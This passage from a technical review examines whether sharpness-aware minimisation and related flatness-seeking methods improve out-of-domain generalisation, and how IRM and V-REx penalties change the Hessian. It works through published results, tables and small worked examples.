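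The evidence for this is suggestive but incomplete. Eigen-SAM targets the top eigenvector and consistently improves accuracy, which comes closer to a causal test than a correlation across unrelated networks does. But the trace fell along with λmax, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Most of the gain over SGD also comes from plain SAM, which adds 2.8 points for ResNet-18, while Eigen-SAM adds a further 0.9. If alignment is as poor in these networks as in the six-layer one, most of SAM's benefit must come from something other than reducing the top eigenvalue.

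The generalisation bound that Luo and colleagues use to justify λmax is also inconclusive. It contains the number of weights times λmax, which is never smaller than the trace, so replacing that product with the trace would tighten the bound. Both the bound and the accuracies concern test data from the same source as the training data.

### SAM at the edge of stability

SAM also affects λmax by changing the curvature at which training becomes unstable for a given learning rate. In ordinary gradient descent, λmax often rises until it reaches the limit of about 2/η described earlier, known as the edge of stability, and then hovers there. Beyond this limit, training would diverge on a quadratic loss, but in a neural network the weights swing more and more widely along the top eigenvector until they reach a region of lower curvature, and λmax drops back.

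Agarwala and Dauphin show that SAM lowers this edge. They study a version whose perturbation is ρg, without rescaling to a fixed length. On a quadratic loss, the update then multiplies the distance from the minimum along an eigenvector by 1 − η(λ + ρλ²), so training is stable only if

η(λmax + ρλmax²) < 2

With ρ = 0.05, SAM lowers the limit on λmax from 20 to 12.4 at a learning rate of η = 0.1, and from 200 to 54 at η = 0.01. The relative reduction therefore depends on the ratio of ρ to the learning rate.

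They first tested this prediction on a fully connected network that separated two CIFAR classes under squared error, with all the data in each batch. At η = 0.004, the formulas give an edge of 500 for gradient descent and about 179 for SAM with ρ = 0.01. The measured values settled close to these limits. (For this network they measured the largest eigenvalue of a matrix closely related to the Hessian, which shows the same behaviour under squared error.)

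They then trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with ordinary batches. λmax rose during training with and without SAM, partly because the learning rate fell towards zero, which raised the edge of stability. SAM kept λmax lower, and for larger ρ, η(λmax + ρλmax²) stayed near 2, often slightly above it. With squared error as the training loss, test error was 4.4% with SAM and 5.3% without.

Agarwala and Dauphin also switched SAM off after the first 2,500 steps (early SAM) or on after them (late SAM). λmax responded quickly, rising towards the ordinary edge of stability when they switched SAM off and falling towards the lower SAM edge when they switched it on. Both schedules generalised better than SGD alone, and late SAM generally did better than early SAM. The benefit of early SAM is hard to attribute to a low final λmax, since most of SAM's effect on λmax disappears once it is off.

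This makes λmax an ambiguous description of a trained network. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.16 has almost the same edge as this version of SAM with a learning rate of 0.1 and ρ = 0.05. Two such runs could end with the same λmax but quite different weights.

The effect also requires a learning rate large enough for training to reach the edge of stability. In a simplified model whose output is a quadratic function of the weights, Agarwala and Dauphin found that SAM strongly suppressed the largest eigenvalue at a learning rate of 0.08. At 0.003, SAM did not reduce it, and in some runs it ended higher than without SAM. This is consistent with Wen and colleagues' theorem for very small learning rates, because the theorem concerns perturbations of fixed length. A perturbation of ρg vanishes at a minimum, so the slow drift vanishes too.

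### Measured spectra of SAM solutions

Kaddour, Silva and colleagues (2022), in *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?*, compared SAM with stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which averages the weights from successive epochs late in training. They trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-100 and a graph network, GIN, on the Python code summarisation task Code2. The baseline optimiser was SGD with momentum for the images and Adam, an adaptive optimiser, for the code. For each solution, they computed λmax on every training batch and took the median.

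| Method | λmax, images | Test accuracy, images | λmax, code | Test F1 score, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 673 | 80.9 | 16.7 | 15.7 |
| SWA | 265 | 82.6 | 16.8 | 16.6 |
| SAM | 237 | 82.8 | 11.3 | 16.3 |
| SAM with averaging | 117 | 83.2 | about 10 | 16.8 |

On the images, lower λmax goes with higher accuracy in every row. On the code task, SWA improved the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) without lowering λmax, while SAM cut λmax by about a third but improved the score less. Four solutions per task are too few to estimate a correlation, but the SWA result shows that better generalisation does not require a lower λmax.

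Kaddour and colleagues plotted the loss along random directions and found that the SAM solution on the code task was a saddle point, where the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. They confirmed this with the full eigenvalue density, which had substantial weight on both negative and positive eigenvalues. The training loss was about 0.18 at the SAM solution but fell to about 0.07 elsewhere in the plotted plane. SAM therefore lowered the top of the spectrum without producing the flat basin that the usual explanation assumes. The network still performed about as well on the test data as the SWA network, whose training loss was much lower.

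The loss around a solution can be asymmetric even where λmax is low. Along the line through the SAM and baseline solutions, moving the SAM solution a short distance towards the baseline gave about twice the loss of moving it the same distance the other way. The loss around the SWA solutions was much more symmetrical, although their λmax was higher. λmax does not measure this asymmetry, because a second derivative predicts the same rise on both sides. Averaging the weights along the SAM run moved them away from the steep side, and gave the lowest λmax and the best test result on both tasks.

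The SWA solution also lay in the same basin as the baseline, while a barrier of high loss separated the SAM solution from the baseline. On CIFAR-100 test images, the SAM network's outputs were less similar to the baseline's than the SWA network's were. So when SAM and SGD networks differ in accuracy, they differ in the functions they compute as well as in curvature.

### What SAM changes reliably

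At commonly used learning rates, SAM should lower λmax relative to the same recipe without it. Foret, Kaddour, Agarwala and their co-authors all measured this reduction, on different networks and with different base optimisers. The reduction is least reliable when the learning rate is very small or the perturbation aligns poorly with the top eigenvector.

There is much less evidence about the rest of the spectrum. The theory predicts a lower trace only for single-example batches, and the clearest comparison of whole spectra is between Eigen-SAM and SAM, with no SGD network as a reference. SAM also does not guarantee a minimum, as the code task shows. Researchers who use SAM to test whether curvature matters, including for accuracy on unseen domains, therefore need a control that changes λmax by a similar amount by other means, such as the learning rate.

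## Do flatness-seeking methods do better on unseen domains, and is flatness the reason?

On DomainBed, methods designed to find flat minima usually beat ERM, and the best do so by two to three percentage points. The evidence that flatness causes these gains is much weaker, because each method also changes something else, such as which features the network learns, how well it fits the training domains, or how many sets of weights are combined in the final network.

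### Weight averaging with SWAD

SWAD uses the loss on held-back images from the training domains to choose which training steps' weights to average. Averaging starts when this loss stops falling and ends once the loss has stayed about 30% above its level when averaging began (20% on VLCS).

Cha and colleagues tested SWAD on the five DomainBed datasets that do not use MNIST digits. It averaged 66.9% accuracy on unseen domains, against a published 63.3% for ERM. Part of this lead comes from longer training on DomainNet, where they used 15,000 steps instead of 5,000. The extra steps alone raised ERM's accuracy there from 40.9% to 44.0%. Their own ERM runs averaged 64.2% over the five datasets, which cuts SWAD's lead from 3.6 points to 2.7.

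*SWAD: Domain Generalization by Seeking Flat Minima* argues that flatness was responsible for SWAD's gains by comparing it on PACS with seven methods known to help ordinary generalisation. All seven raised accuracy on new images from the training domains, but only plain weight averaging (SWA) significantly raised it on the unseen domain. CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another, gained 1.0 point in the training domains and lost 1.5 on the unseen one. So better ordinary accuracy does not guarantee better OOD accuracy. But the comparison does not isolate flatness as the cause, because SAM also seeks flat minima and gained only 0.2 points on the unseen domain, well within the noise.

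When to average matters too. Across PACS and VLCS, averaging the weights at every step over a fixed window gave 81.7%, hardly better than averaging them at every hundredth step (81.6%). Choosing the window by the loss on held-back data raised the figure to 83.0%. Much of SWAD's advantage over earlier averaging schemes therefore comes from leaving out overfitted weights.

SAM followed by SWAD averaged 65.5%, 1.4 points below ERM followed by SWAD. Cha and colleagues conjecture that SAM makes the weights along a run too similar for averaging to help much. That explanation depends on the diversity of the averaged weights, which is a different property from flatness.

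### Four methods that modify SAM

*Sharpness-Aware Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced SAGM. SAM minimises only the perturbed loss, while SAGM also minimises the ordinary loss and the gap between the two. This combined objective encourages the gradients at the original and perturbed points to agree.

FAD, proposed by Zhang and colleagues, penalises the rise in loss and the gradient near the weights. Each update needs four gradients. The first two are the same as SAM's, and FAD uses their difference as the direction of a second perturbation. In the quadratic example from the previous section, the gradient (1, 1) is 45 degrees from the top eigenvector, while the difference between SAM's two gradients, about (0.71, 0.07), is 6 degrees from it. The difference is closer because it is approximately proportional to the Hessian times the gradient,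 and multiplying by the Hessian is one step of power iteration. FAD should therefore act on λmax more directly than SAM does.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Domain-Inspired Sharpness-Aware Minimization Under Domain Shifts*, changed only the direction of SAM's perturbation. In ordinary SAM, a domain that the network has not yet learned well tends to have a large gradient and so dominates the perturbation. Their method, DISAM, chooses the perturbation after subtracting c times the variance of the domain losses from the average loss. With M domains of equal size, the gradient of domain i then has the weight

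1/M − (2c/M)(Lᵢ − L̄)

where Lᵢ is the domain's loss and L̄ the average loss. With losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 and the default c = 0.1, the weights are 0.353, 0.340 and 0.307 instead of 0.333 each. V-REx penalises the same variance in the training objective, whereas DISAM uses it only to direct the perturbation.

Song, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DGSAM*, perturb the weights once for each domain:

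1. Put the S training domains in random order.
2. Compute the gradient of the first domain's loss and move a distance ρ along it.
3. From the new point, do the same for each remaining domain in turn.
4. Compute the first domain's gradient again at the final point.
5. Return to the starting weights and take the training step with all the gradients collected.

Each update needs S + 1 single-domain gradients, while SAM needs 2S. With the three training domains of PACS, this reduced the measured time per update by 22%.

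### How large are the gains?

Song and colleagues compared these methods on the same five datasets, taking many of the figures from earlier papers. All the methods start from a 50-layer ResNet pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy on unseen domains, in per cent:

| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 77.3 | 67.0 | 47.0 | 42.3 | 63.8 |
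| SAM | 85.8 | 79.4 | 69.6 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 64.5 |
| FAD | 88.2 | 78.9 | 69.2 | 45.7 | 44.4 | 65.3 |
| DISAM | 87.1 | 79.9 | 70.3 | 46.6 | 45.4 | 65.9 |
| SAGM | 86.6 | 80.0 | 70.1 | 48.8 | 45.0 | 66.1 |
| SWAD | 88.1 | 79.1 | 70.6 | 50.0 | 46.5 | 66.9 |
| DGSAM | 88.5 | 81.4 | 70.8 | 49.9 | 45.5 | 67.2 |

DGSAM combined with SWAD reached 67.8%. In the same comparison, IRM and V-REx, which directly target differences between domains, scored 61.6% and 61.9%, both below ERM.

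The ranking of the best methods is uncertain, because results vary between laboratories about as much as between methods. When Zhang and colleagues reran SWAD for the FAD paper, they got 65.3%, 1.6 points below the original figure. The DISAM paper gives that method 66.4%, half a point more than the table does. The SAM figures are identical in the SWAD, DISAM and DGSAM papers, so they are one set of results, not three replications.

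Comparisons within one laboratory are more reliable. In the FAD experiments, ERM with Adam averaged 63.3% on these five datasets, SAM 64.1%, and FAD and SWAD both 65.3%. Gains over ERM of about one point for plain SAM and two for FAD and SWAD therefore seem well supported.

SAM can also do worse than ERM, as it did on TerraIncognita at every perturbation size tried in the DISAM paper. At the default size, SAM's accuracy on held-out images from the training domains was 88.9%, compared with 93.6% for ERM, so it had trouble fitting even the domains it trained on. Compared with SAM, DISAM raised accuracy on those images to 94.8%, and on the unseen domain from 43.3% to 47.9%. About half of DISAM's average gain over SAM comes from this one dataset. Better fitting of the training domains explains that part of the gain at least as well as lower sharpness does.

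The results also depend on the starting network. Zhang and colleagues repeated the DISAM experiments with CLIP, fine-tuning its image encoder with an existing method that averaged 77.9% on its own. Adding SAM lowered the average to 76.9%, mainly because of a 4.5-point drop on DomainNet, while adding DISAM raised it to 78.8%.

### Did lower curvature go with higher accuracy?

The FAD paper gives the clearest measurements. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on the art, cartoon and photo domains of PACS, leaving out sketches, and estimated λmax by power iteration and the trace by Hutchinson's method. The table lists these values with each optimiser's average accuracy over all four choices of unseen domain. GAM is an earlier optimiser that penalises only the largest gradient near the weights, and AdamW is Adam with a different form of weight decay.

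| Optimiser | λmax | Trace | PACS accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 137.35 | 1,513.05 | 79.9 |
| Adam | 131.25 | 1,381.86 | 84.2 |
| AdamW | 150.38 | 1,048.74 | 83.6 |
| SAM | 1.76 | 7.60 | 85.3 |
| GAM | 1.56 | 6.11 | 86.1 |
| FAD | 0.70 | 4.63 | 88.2 |

The optimiser with the lower λmax has the higher accuracy in 14 of the 15 pairs (τ = −0.87), which at first sight strongly supports flatness. The trace gives the same τ.

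The sizes of the changes in λmax and accuracy correspond less well. SAM reduced λmax to about a seventy-fifth of Adam's value and gained 1.1 points of accuracy. FAD reduced λmax by a further factor of 2.5 and gained another 2.9 points. SGD and Adam differ by less than 5% in λmax but by 4.3 points in accuracy, so something other than λmax must have a large effect. Zhang and colleagues suggest that SGD is more sensitive to its settings and that DomainBed's 20 random trials are too few to tune it. The table also covers only six optimisers, and each spectrum comes from one choice of unseen domain, while the accuracies are averaged over four.

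Extra computation does not explain FAD's lead. FAD averaged 78.7% across PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and NICO++ (a dataset of objects in different settings) after 5,000 steps. Adam averaged 77.3% after 15,000 steps, which took nearly as long.

Song and colleagues measured sharpness separately for each domain, as the largest rise in loss near the weights. They trained on five DomainNet domains and left out infographics. Average sharpness over the training domains was 4.79 with SAM and 2.98 with DGSAM. On infographics, it was 70.59 with SAM and 42.46 with DGSAM. The network that was flatter on the training domains was also flatter on the unseen one, but both networks were more than 14 times as sharp on infographics as on the training domains. The training measurements therefore badly underestimated sharpness on infographics.

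For DGSAM, the sharpness of the total loss is 6.41, higher than for any single training domain. But the total loss is the average of the domain losses, so its largest rise cannot exceed the average of their largest rises, which is 2.98. Either the total is on a different scale or the search for the largest rise was inexact.

### Eight SAM variants on four shifts

Schapiro and Zhao (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, compared Adam with eight versions of SAM on four datasets:

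- Rotated MNIST, where the test digits are turned by 60 degrees.
- Color MNIST, where every test pixel is brighter by a constant. (This is not the Colored MNIST described earlier, because colour does not predict the label.)
- Covertype, a table of forest measurements sorted by distance from water.
- Portraits, yearbook photographs sorted by date, where the task is to predict gender.

The table gives accuracy on the shifted data, in per cent, for Adam, SAM and the two strongest variants:

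| Optimiser | Rotated MNIST | Color MNIST | Covertype | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 25.26 | 84.97 | 69.75 | 86.43 |
| SAM | 26.10 | 93.88 | 72.31 | 87.77 |
| FisherSAM | 27.23 | 96.53 | 73.09 | 88.67 |
| FriendlySAM | 26.80 | 95.61 | 73.64 | 90.80 |

Schapiro and Zhao report that SAM outperforms Adam by 4.76% on average, where each improvement is divided by Adam's accuracy. The mean gain in accuracy is 3.4 percentage points, and about two-thirds of it comes from Color MNIST, where Adam's results also varied most between runs. The gains on the other three datasets are 0.8, 2.6 and 1.3 points.

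They also report 8.01% for "the strongest SAM variants". That figure uses the best variant for each dataset, chosen by accuracy on the shifted data, so no single method achieved it. FriendlySAM, the best overall, gained 5.1 points on average.

The cause of these gains is unclear because SAM, with Adam as its base optimiser, used a learning rate of 0.01, while the Adam baseline used 0.001. A tenfold difference in learning rate can change both λmax and generalisation, even without SAM's perturbation. A fair test would have tuned Adam over the same range of learning rates.

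Schapiro and Zhao suggest a curvature-based explanation for FisherSAM. This variant scales the perturbation by an estimate of the Fisher information matrix, which they treat as equal to the Hessian under cross-entropy. The two matrices are closely related but generally differ for a neural network, and FisherSAM estimates only the Fisher matrix's diagonal, using squared batch gradients. These approximations make it doubtful that FisherSAM measures curvature accurately enough for the explanation to hold.

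A second experiment shows how much the training data matter compared with the optimiser. The networks trained on unlabelled data from domains between the training and test domains, such as digits rotated less than the test digits, using their own predictions as labels. On Rotated MNIST, this raised Adam's accuracy from 25.3% to 93.8%, and using SAM instead of Adam added 0.7 points. On Color MNIST, it reduced SAM's lead over Adam from 8.9 points to 0.5.

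### Does SAM help by balancing features?

Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, offer an explanation that does not depend on flatness. When several features predict the label, SGD tends to learn the easiest one well and the rest poorly. They argue that SAM slows the learning of features the network already uses well, so the network can learn the others better.

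To measure how well a network has learned a feature, they keep its internal layers fixed and train a new final layer to predict that feature. The data for this step are balanced, so that one feature gives no information about the other. They call the feature with the lower error under SGD the easy one. The table gives these errors in per cent:

| Dataset | Easy feature | SGD | SAM | Hard feature | SGD | SAM |
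|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | hair colour | 10.9 | 8.7 | gender | 20.9 | 15.1 |
| Waterbirds | bird type | 11.7 | 7.8 | background | 21.8 | 19.7 |
| CIFAR-MNIST | digit | 0.1 | 0.1 | CIFAR picture | 12.7 | 10.2 |
| FMNIST-MNIST | digit | 5.8 | 0.3 | clothing picture | 11.6 | 10.5 |

CelebA contains photographs of faces, and Waterbirds shows land and water birds on backgrounds that usually match the type of bird. CIFAR-MNIST and FMNIST-MNIST pair a digit with another picture. SAM matched or beat SGD on every feature. The hard feature improved more on CelebA and CIFAR-MNIST, as the balancing account predicts. The easy feature improved more on Waterbirds and FMNIST-MNIST, so on those datasets SAM learned better features in general but did not balance them better.

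Springer and colleagues studied the mechanism in a small network with one easy and one hard feature, using a version of SAM that perturbs only the final layer. Suppose the final layer gives the easy feature a weight of 2 and the hard feature a weight of 1, and the gradient is five times as large for the easy weight. A perturbation of length 1 then reduces the weights to about 1.02 and 0.80, which cuts the easy feature's influence on the update by almost half and the hard feature's by only 20%.

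This also changes how much each training example counts. If the easy feature classifies an example correctly and the hard feature classifies it incorrectly, the example's margin is the easy feature's weight minus the hard feature's. At the original weights, the margin is 2 − 1 = 1 and the example's contribution to the gradient is scaled by 0.27. At the perturbed weights, the margin is about 0.22 and the factor rises to 0.45. The update therefore depends more on the examples from which the network can still learn the hard feature.

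They then built training procedures that impose either the change in feature influence or the change in example weights, without SAM's perturbation. Each improved learning of the hard feature by a similar amount, and the two combined matched that version of SAM. This is direct causal evidence that reweighting alone can produce the benefit, at least in the small network. On CelebA and Waterbirds, they confirmed that SAM weights examples more evenly, but they could not check the change in feature influence.

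Better features do not always improve accuracy on an unseen domain. SAM also improved the background feature on Waterbirds, and a classifier that identifies birds by the background will fail when the backgrounds change. Springer and colleagues report gains on all these datasets and on DomainBed after retraining the final layer for the new task. The DomainBed comparisons above test on the unseen domain without retraining the final layer on it, so Springer and colleagues' account can explain those gains only if the original final layer also relies on the additional features.

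### Diversity as an explanation for weight averaging

Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues argue in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) that flatness does not explain why averaging weights helps under a shift. They object that the shift term in Cha and colleagues' bound does not depend on flatness, as explained earlier, and that SAM can find flatter minima than weight averaging but still do worse on unseen domains.

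Their alternative starts from the averaging of predictions. If M models have the same bias, variance and covariance, the expected squared error of their average prediction is

bias² + variance/M + (1 − 1/M) · covariance

Here the variance measures how much a model's prediction changes from one training run to another, and the covariance measures how much two models tend to make the same errors. Suppose the squared bias is 0.05 and the variance is 0.10, so a single model's error is 0.15. Averaging 20 models reduces the error to 0.131 if they are similar, with a covariance of 0.08, and to 0.074 if they are more diverse, with a covariance of 0.02. Ramé and colleagues argue that the variance grows when the mix of inputs changes, so averaging should help most under that kind of shift. Their method therefore averages the weights of networks from separate training runs with different settings, whereas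 SWAD averages weights from a single run.

This account also fits the poor result of combining SAM with SWAD. If SAM makes the weights along a training run more alike, it raises the covariance and averaging helps less.

Curvature still matters to this argument. Averaging weights gives nearly the same predictions as averaging outputs only if the networks are close enough together, and the formula needs an extra term for the difference between the two. If the loss rises steeply between the networks, their average will perform poorly. Averaging may therefore need a connected region of low loss to work, while the networks' diversity determines how much it helps.

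### Flat models that generalise badly

Wen, Li and Ma (2023) questioned the link between flatness and generalisation more directly in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*. They studied two-layer ReLU networks and found that whether flatness implies good generalisation depends on the data and the architecture. In some cases it provably does. In others, some of the flattest models generalise badly, and algorithms that minimise sharpness also fail to generalise. In a third group of cases, some of the flattest models generalise badly, but these algorithms still find models that generalise well.

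In those last cases, flatness cannot fully explain success, because it does not distinguish the good models from the bad. Some other property of the training process must make the good ones more likely. Some of the flattest models also generalise badly, which contradicts the claim that the flattest networks are guaranteed to do well.

These results concern small networks and ordinary test data, so they do not measure how often the problem arises when the domain changes. Schapiro and Zhao connect them to a bound they proved for training on gradually changing domains. The bound includes sharpness but is asymptotically no better than an earlier one without it. The two authors see this as a further sign that the theory behind SAM does not explain its performance.

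### Replies in defence of flatness

Song and colleagues argue that earlier work measured the wrong kind of sharpness. A minimum can be flat in the pooled loss but sharp in each domain's loss, which they call a "fake flat minimum". On this view, SAM's gains are modest because it flattens only the pooled loss, and DGSAM does better because it flattens each domain's loss.

The argument is sound for λmax. In the earlier example of two domains that curve in perpendicular directions, each domain has a λmax of 10 but the pooled loss has a λmax of 5. Suppose both domains have a single non-zero eigenvalue of 6 in the same direction at another minimum, so the pooled loss has a λmax of 6. Pooled λmax is lower at the first minimum, although each domain is flatter at the second. The trace doesn't have this problem, because the trace of an average is the average of the traces. The pooled trace is 10 at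 the first minimum and 6 at the second.

A pooled loss can also be flat because the domains' slopes cancel. If one domain's loss is |x − 1| and the other's is |x + 1|, their average is 1 everywhere between −1 and 1, so it is flat at x = 0. But a step of length ρ from there raises one domain's loss by ρ and lowers the other's by the same amount, so the largest rise in each domain is ρ. This rise is the sharpness that Song and colleagues measure. Both domains' second derivatives are zero at x = 0, so even computing λmax for each domain separately would not reveal the conflict. Part of DGSAM's lower sharpness may therefore come from better agreement between the domains' gradients rather than lower curvature.

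Combining flatness-seeking methods with weight averaging can still improve accuracy, despite the result for SAM. In the FAD experiments, SWAD averaged 66.5% with FAD and 65.3% with Adam, and DGSAM also improved when combined with SWAD. These results count against the idea that flattening always removes the diversity that averaging needs. However, the extra gain may not come from lower curvature, because FAD and DGSAM also change the path training takes.

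A defender of flatness could also argue that balanced features are what a flatter solution looks like, but whether this holds depends on how flatness is measured. The network f(x) = (q₁k₁ + q₂k₂)x, used earlier to illustrate attention, behaves on the training data like a network with two identical inputs, one for each product. Rotating q and k by 45 degrees from (1, 0) moves it from relying on one input to relying on both equally. As shown earlier, this rotation lowers adaptive sharpness but leaves λmax unchanged, so the balanced network is flatter only by the first measure.

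## What do invariant risk minimisation and risk extrapolation do to the Hessian?

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) each add a penalty to the average training loss. Neither penalty contains λmax, but both can still affect curvature. The penalty leads training to different weights, where the average loss may have a different Hessian. It also adds its own Hessian to that of the average loss. These two effects can change curvature in opposite directions, so a claim that either method finds flatter or sharper minima is hard to interpret unless we know whether the Hessian was measured with or without the penalty.

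### The two objectives

IRM splits a network into a feature extractor Φ and a classifier, which must be optimal in every training domain at once. Enforcing this condition exactly would mean solving an optimisation problem inside another one, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty and called the result IRMv1. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, set out the reasoning:

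1. Let Φ output a single number, which the classifier multiplies by a constant π.
2. Doubling Φ and halving π changes no prediction, so we can fix π at 1.
3. If a domain's loss is convex in π, then π = 1 is optimal for that domain exactly when the loss has zero slope with respect to π at that point.
4. Penalise the square of this slope.

With Rₑ for the loss in domain e and β for the penalty weight, the objective is

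IRMv1 = average over domains of [Rₑ + β(dRₑ/dπ)²], with the slope taken at π = 1

The invariant risk minimisation penalty is zero when scaling all the network's outputs slightly up or down by the same factor would not lower the loss in any domain.

V-REx penalises differences between the domain losses themselves:

V-REx = R̄ + β · average of (Rₑ − R̄)²

Here R̄ is the average of the domain losses. *Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) uses this form, whereas *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* sums the losses. With three domains, a penalty weight of 100 in the summed version corresponds to about 33 in the averaged one, so penalty weights published for the two versions are not directly comparable.

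V-REx is meant to find a predictor whose loss is the same in every training domain. A loss that does not vary with the differences between those domains should change little when the test domain exaggerates them. The V-REx paper proves a version of this for linear models. Equal losses identify the true causal coefficients if the training domains include three distinct interventions on each input, each setting the input's value from outside.

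### The Hessian of the V-REx penalty

Let gₑ and Hₑ be the gradient and Hessian of the loss in domain e, and ḡ and H̄ their averages over the domains. Differentiating the variance once gives

gradient of the penalty = 2 · average of (Rₑ − R̄)(gₑ − ḡ)

Both factors depend on the weights, so the product rule gives two terms in the second derivative:

Hessian of the penalty = 2 · average of [(Rₑ − R̄)(Hₑ − H̄) + (gₑ − ḡ)(gₑ − ḡ)ᵀ]

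We can call these the loss-difference term and the gradient term. The gradient term is an average of outer products of vectors with themselves, so it can add curvature but never remove it. The loss-difference term is zero when all the domain losses are equal. At weights where V-REx has equalised the losses, its objective is therefore at least as sharp as the pooled loss.

The penalty adds curvature in very few directions. The differences gₑ − ḡ add up to zero, so three training domains give at most two independent directions, however many weights the network has. At most two eigenvalues can then rise above the λmax of the pooled loss. If the network fits every training example with zero loss, all the gradients are zero and the penalty adds no curvature.

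The loss-difference term can be negative. Suppose that y = x + noise in two domains. In domain A the input has variance 4 and the noise has variance 1, and in domain B the input has variance 1 and the noise has variance 4. At the correct weight, w = 1, the squared loss is 1 in A and 4 in B. Both gradients are zero there, and the curvature is 8 in A and 2 in B. The loss is lower where the curvature is higher, so the penalty's curvature is −9, and the full objective has curvature 5 − 9β.

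For any β above 0.56, the correct weight is therefore a local maximum of the V-REx objective. At β = 100, the objective is lowest near w = 0 and w = 2, where the losses in the two domains are nearly equal, at about 5, but both are higher than at w = 1. The V-REx paper acknowledges that V-REx cannot distinguish a noisy domain from one that the model has not yet learned. In its experiments on synthetic linear data with unequal noise, IRM succeeded and V-REx did badly. IRM handles the example here correctly because the slope with respect to π is zero in both domains at w = 1.

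### A linear example with three domains

A regression with one reliable input and one spurious input shows how much the choice of Hessian matters. Let x₁ and ε be independent standard normal variables, and let

y = x₁ + ε and x₂ = s·y + noise of variance 1

The relation between x₁ and y is the same in every domain. The input x₂ is an effect of y, and the strength of that effect, s, is 0, 0.5 and 1 in the three training domains and −1 in the test domain. The predictor is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the loss is the mean squared error.

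ERM uses both inputs because x₂ helps on average in training. Its weights are (16/19, 6/19), or about (0.84, 0.32). Its losses in the three training domains are 1.12, 0.81 and 0.59, which average 0.84, but its test loss is 2.06. The invariant weights (1, 0) have a loss of 1.00 in every domain, including the test domain.

In domain s, the Hessian has rows (2, 2s) and (2s, 4s² + 2). Its average over the training domains has rows (2, 1) and (1, 3.67), with a λmax of 4.14. The Hessian of any linear regression with squared error is the same at all weights, so the pooled loss has the same λmax at the ERM weights as at the invariant ones.

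At (1, 0), all the domain losses are equal, and the gradients are (0, 0), (0, −1) and (0, −2). The differences between these gradients give the V-REx penalty a curvature of 4/3 along w₂ and none along w₁. With β = 100, the V-REx objective's Hessian has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 137), so λmax is about 137. V-REx generalises better but ends at a point about 33 times as sharp by this measure. Almost all of that curvature comes from the weighted penalty, so doubling β would nearly double λmax.

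The minimum of this objective is at about (1.000, 0.007), slightly away from (1, 0), because the pooled loss still decreases as w₂ rises from 0. At the minimum, λmax is 131 and the test loss is 1.02.

At the ERM weights, the Hessian of the V-REx objective has eigenvalues of about 56 and −64. A researcher who compared λmax on this objective would conclude that the ERM weights are flatter, although they are not a minimum of it and have twice the test loss. Power iteration without a shift would return −64 instead of λmax.

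### IRMv1 adds curvature in a different direction

Arjovsky and colleagues note that, for a linear predictor with squared loss, the weights that satisfy the IRMv1 condition in one domain form an ellipsoid. In this example, the three training domains each give an ellipse, and the three ellipses meet only at (0, 0) and (1, 0). The predictor at (0, 0) always outputs zero, so it satisfies the condition because multiplying zero by a constant changes nothing.

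At (1, 0), changing w₁ rescales the prediction, and the IRMv1 penalty is sensitive to that scale. With β = 100, the penalty adds a curvature of 800 along w₁, so λmax is about 802. It adds no curvature along w₂. If w₁ stays at 1, the penalty in domain s grows only as 4(2s² + 1)²w₂⁴, which is 0.0036 for w₂ = 0.1 and s = 1.

IRMv1 therefore only weakly discourages a small reliance on the spurious input. With β = 100, the minimum of its objective has a weight of about 0.10 on x₂ and a test loss of 1.22. A larger λmax on the penalised objective therefore need not mean less reliance on the spurious input, because the extra curvature can lie in a direction unrelated to that input. This comparison does not show that V-REx is better, because the two methods' penalty weights are in different units.

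*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) analyses a similar problem with two training domains. The IRMv1 conditions leave four isolated solutions: the invariant one, the zero predictor and two that are not invariant. One of the non-invariant solutions has a lower training loss than the invariant one. A relaxed version of the problem has a saddle point near the invariant solution. Some training runs first approach the line of invariant solutions, but all end at a non-invariant one. λmax would not reveal the saddle, because training escapes in a direction of negative curvature.

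### The same predictors in a product network

Now replace w₂ with a product of two weights, p·q, as in the two-weight network from earlier sections. The model can represent exactly the same predictors. Let p and q be equal, as they remain if training starts from equal values. The table compares the ERM solution with the V-REx solution for β = 100:

| λmax measured on | ERM | V-REx | Effect of V-REx |
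|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, pooled loss | 4.14 | 4.14 | none |
| Linear model, each method's own objective | 4.14 | 131 | sharper |
| Product network, pooled loss | 2.97 | 2.01 | flatter |
| Product network, each method's own objective | 2.97 | 2.10 | flatter |

The test losses are 2.06 for ERM and 1.02 for V-REx in every row. Depending on the model and the Hessian, V-REx leaves λmax unchanged, raises it about thirtyfold or lowers it by about a third.

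The large curvature disappears in the product network because p and q are small. Both are about 0.086 at the V-REx solution, so a small change in p changes the product by less than a tenth as much. The curvature of 131 is therefore multiplied by p² + q², or 0.015, which gives about 2. A larger β would not change the result much, because p·q shrinks roughly in proportion as the penalty's curvature grows.

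The Hessian of the product network's pooled loss also has an eigenvalue of −0.92 at the V-REx solution. The pooled loss would still fall there if the network used x₂ more, so the low λmax does not indicate a flat minimum.

### A Landau theory of the penalties

Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, explain why the product form behaves so differently, using the physicist Lev Landau's method for analysing phase transitions. When a heated magnet is close to losing its magnetisation, the magnetisation is small, so its first few powers determine what happens. Wang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a spurious feature that a network has almost stopped using. They write the feature's influence on the prediction as a product wθ, expand the objective around w = θ = 0, and classify each penalty by the lowest power it contributes.

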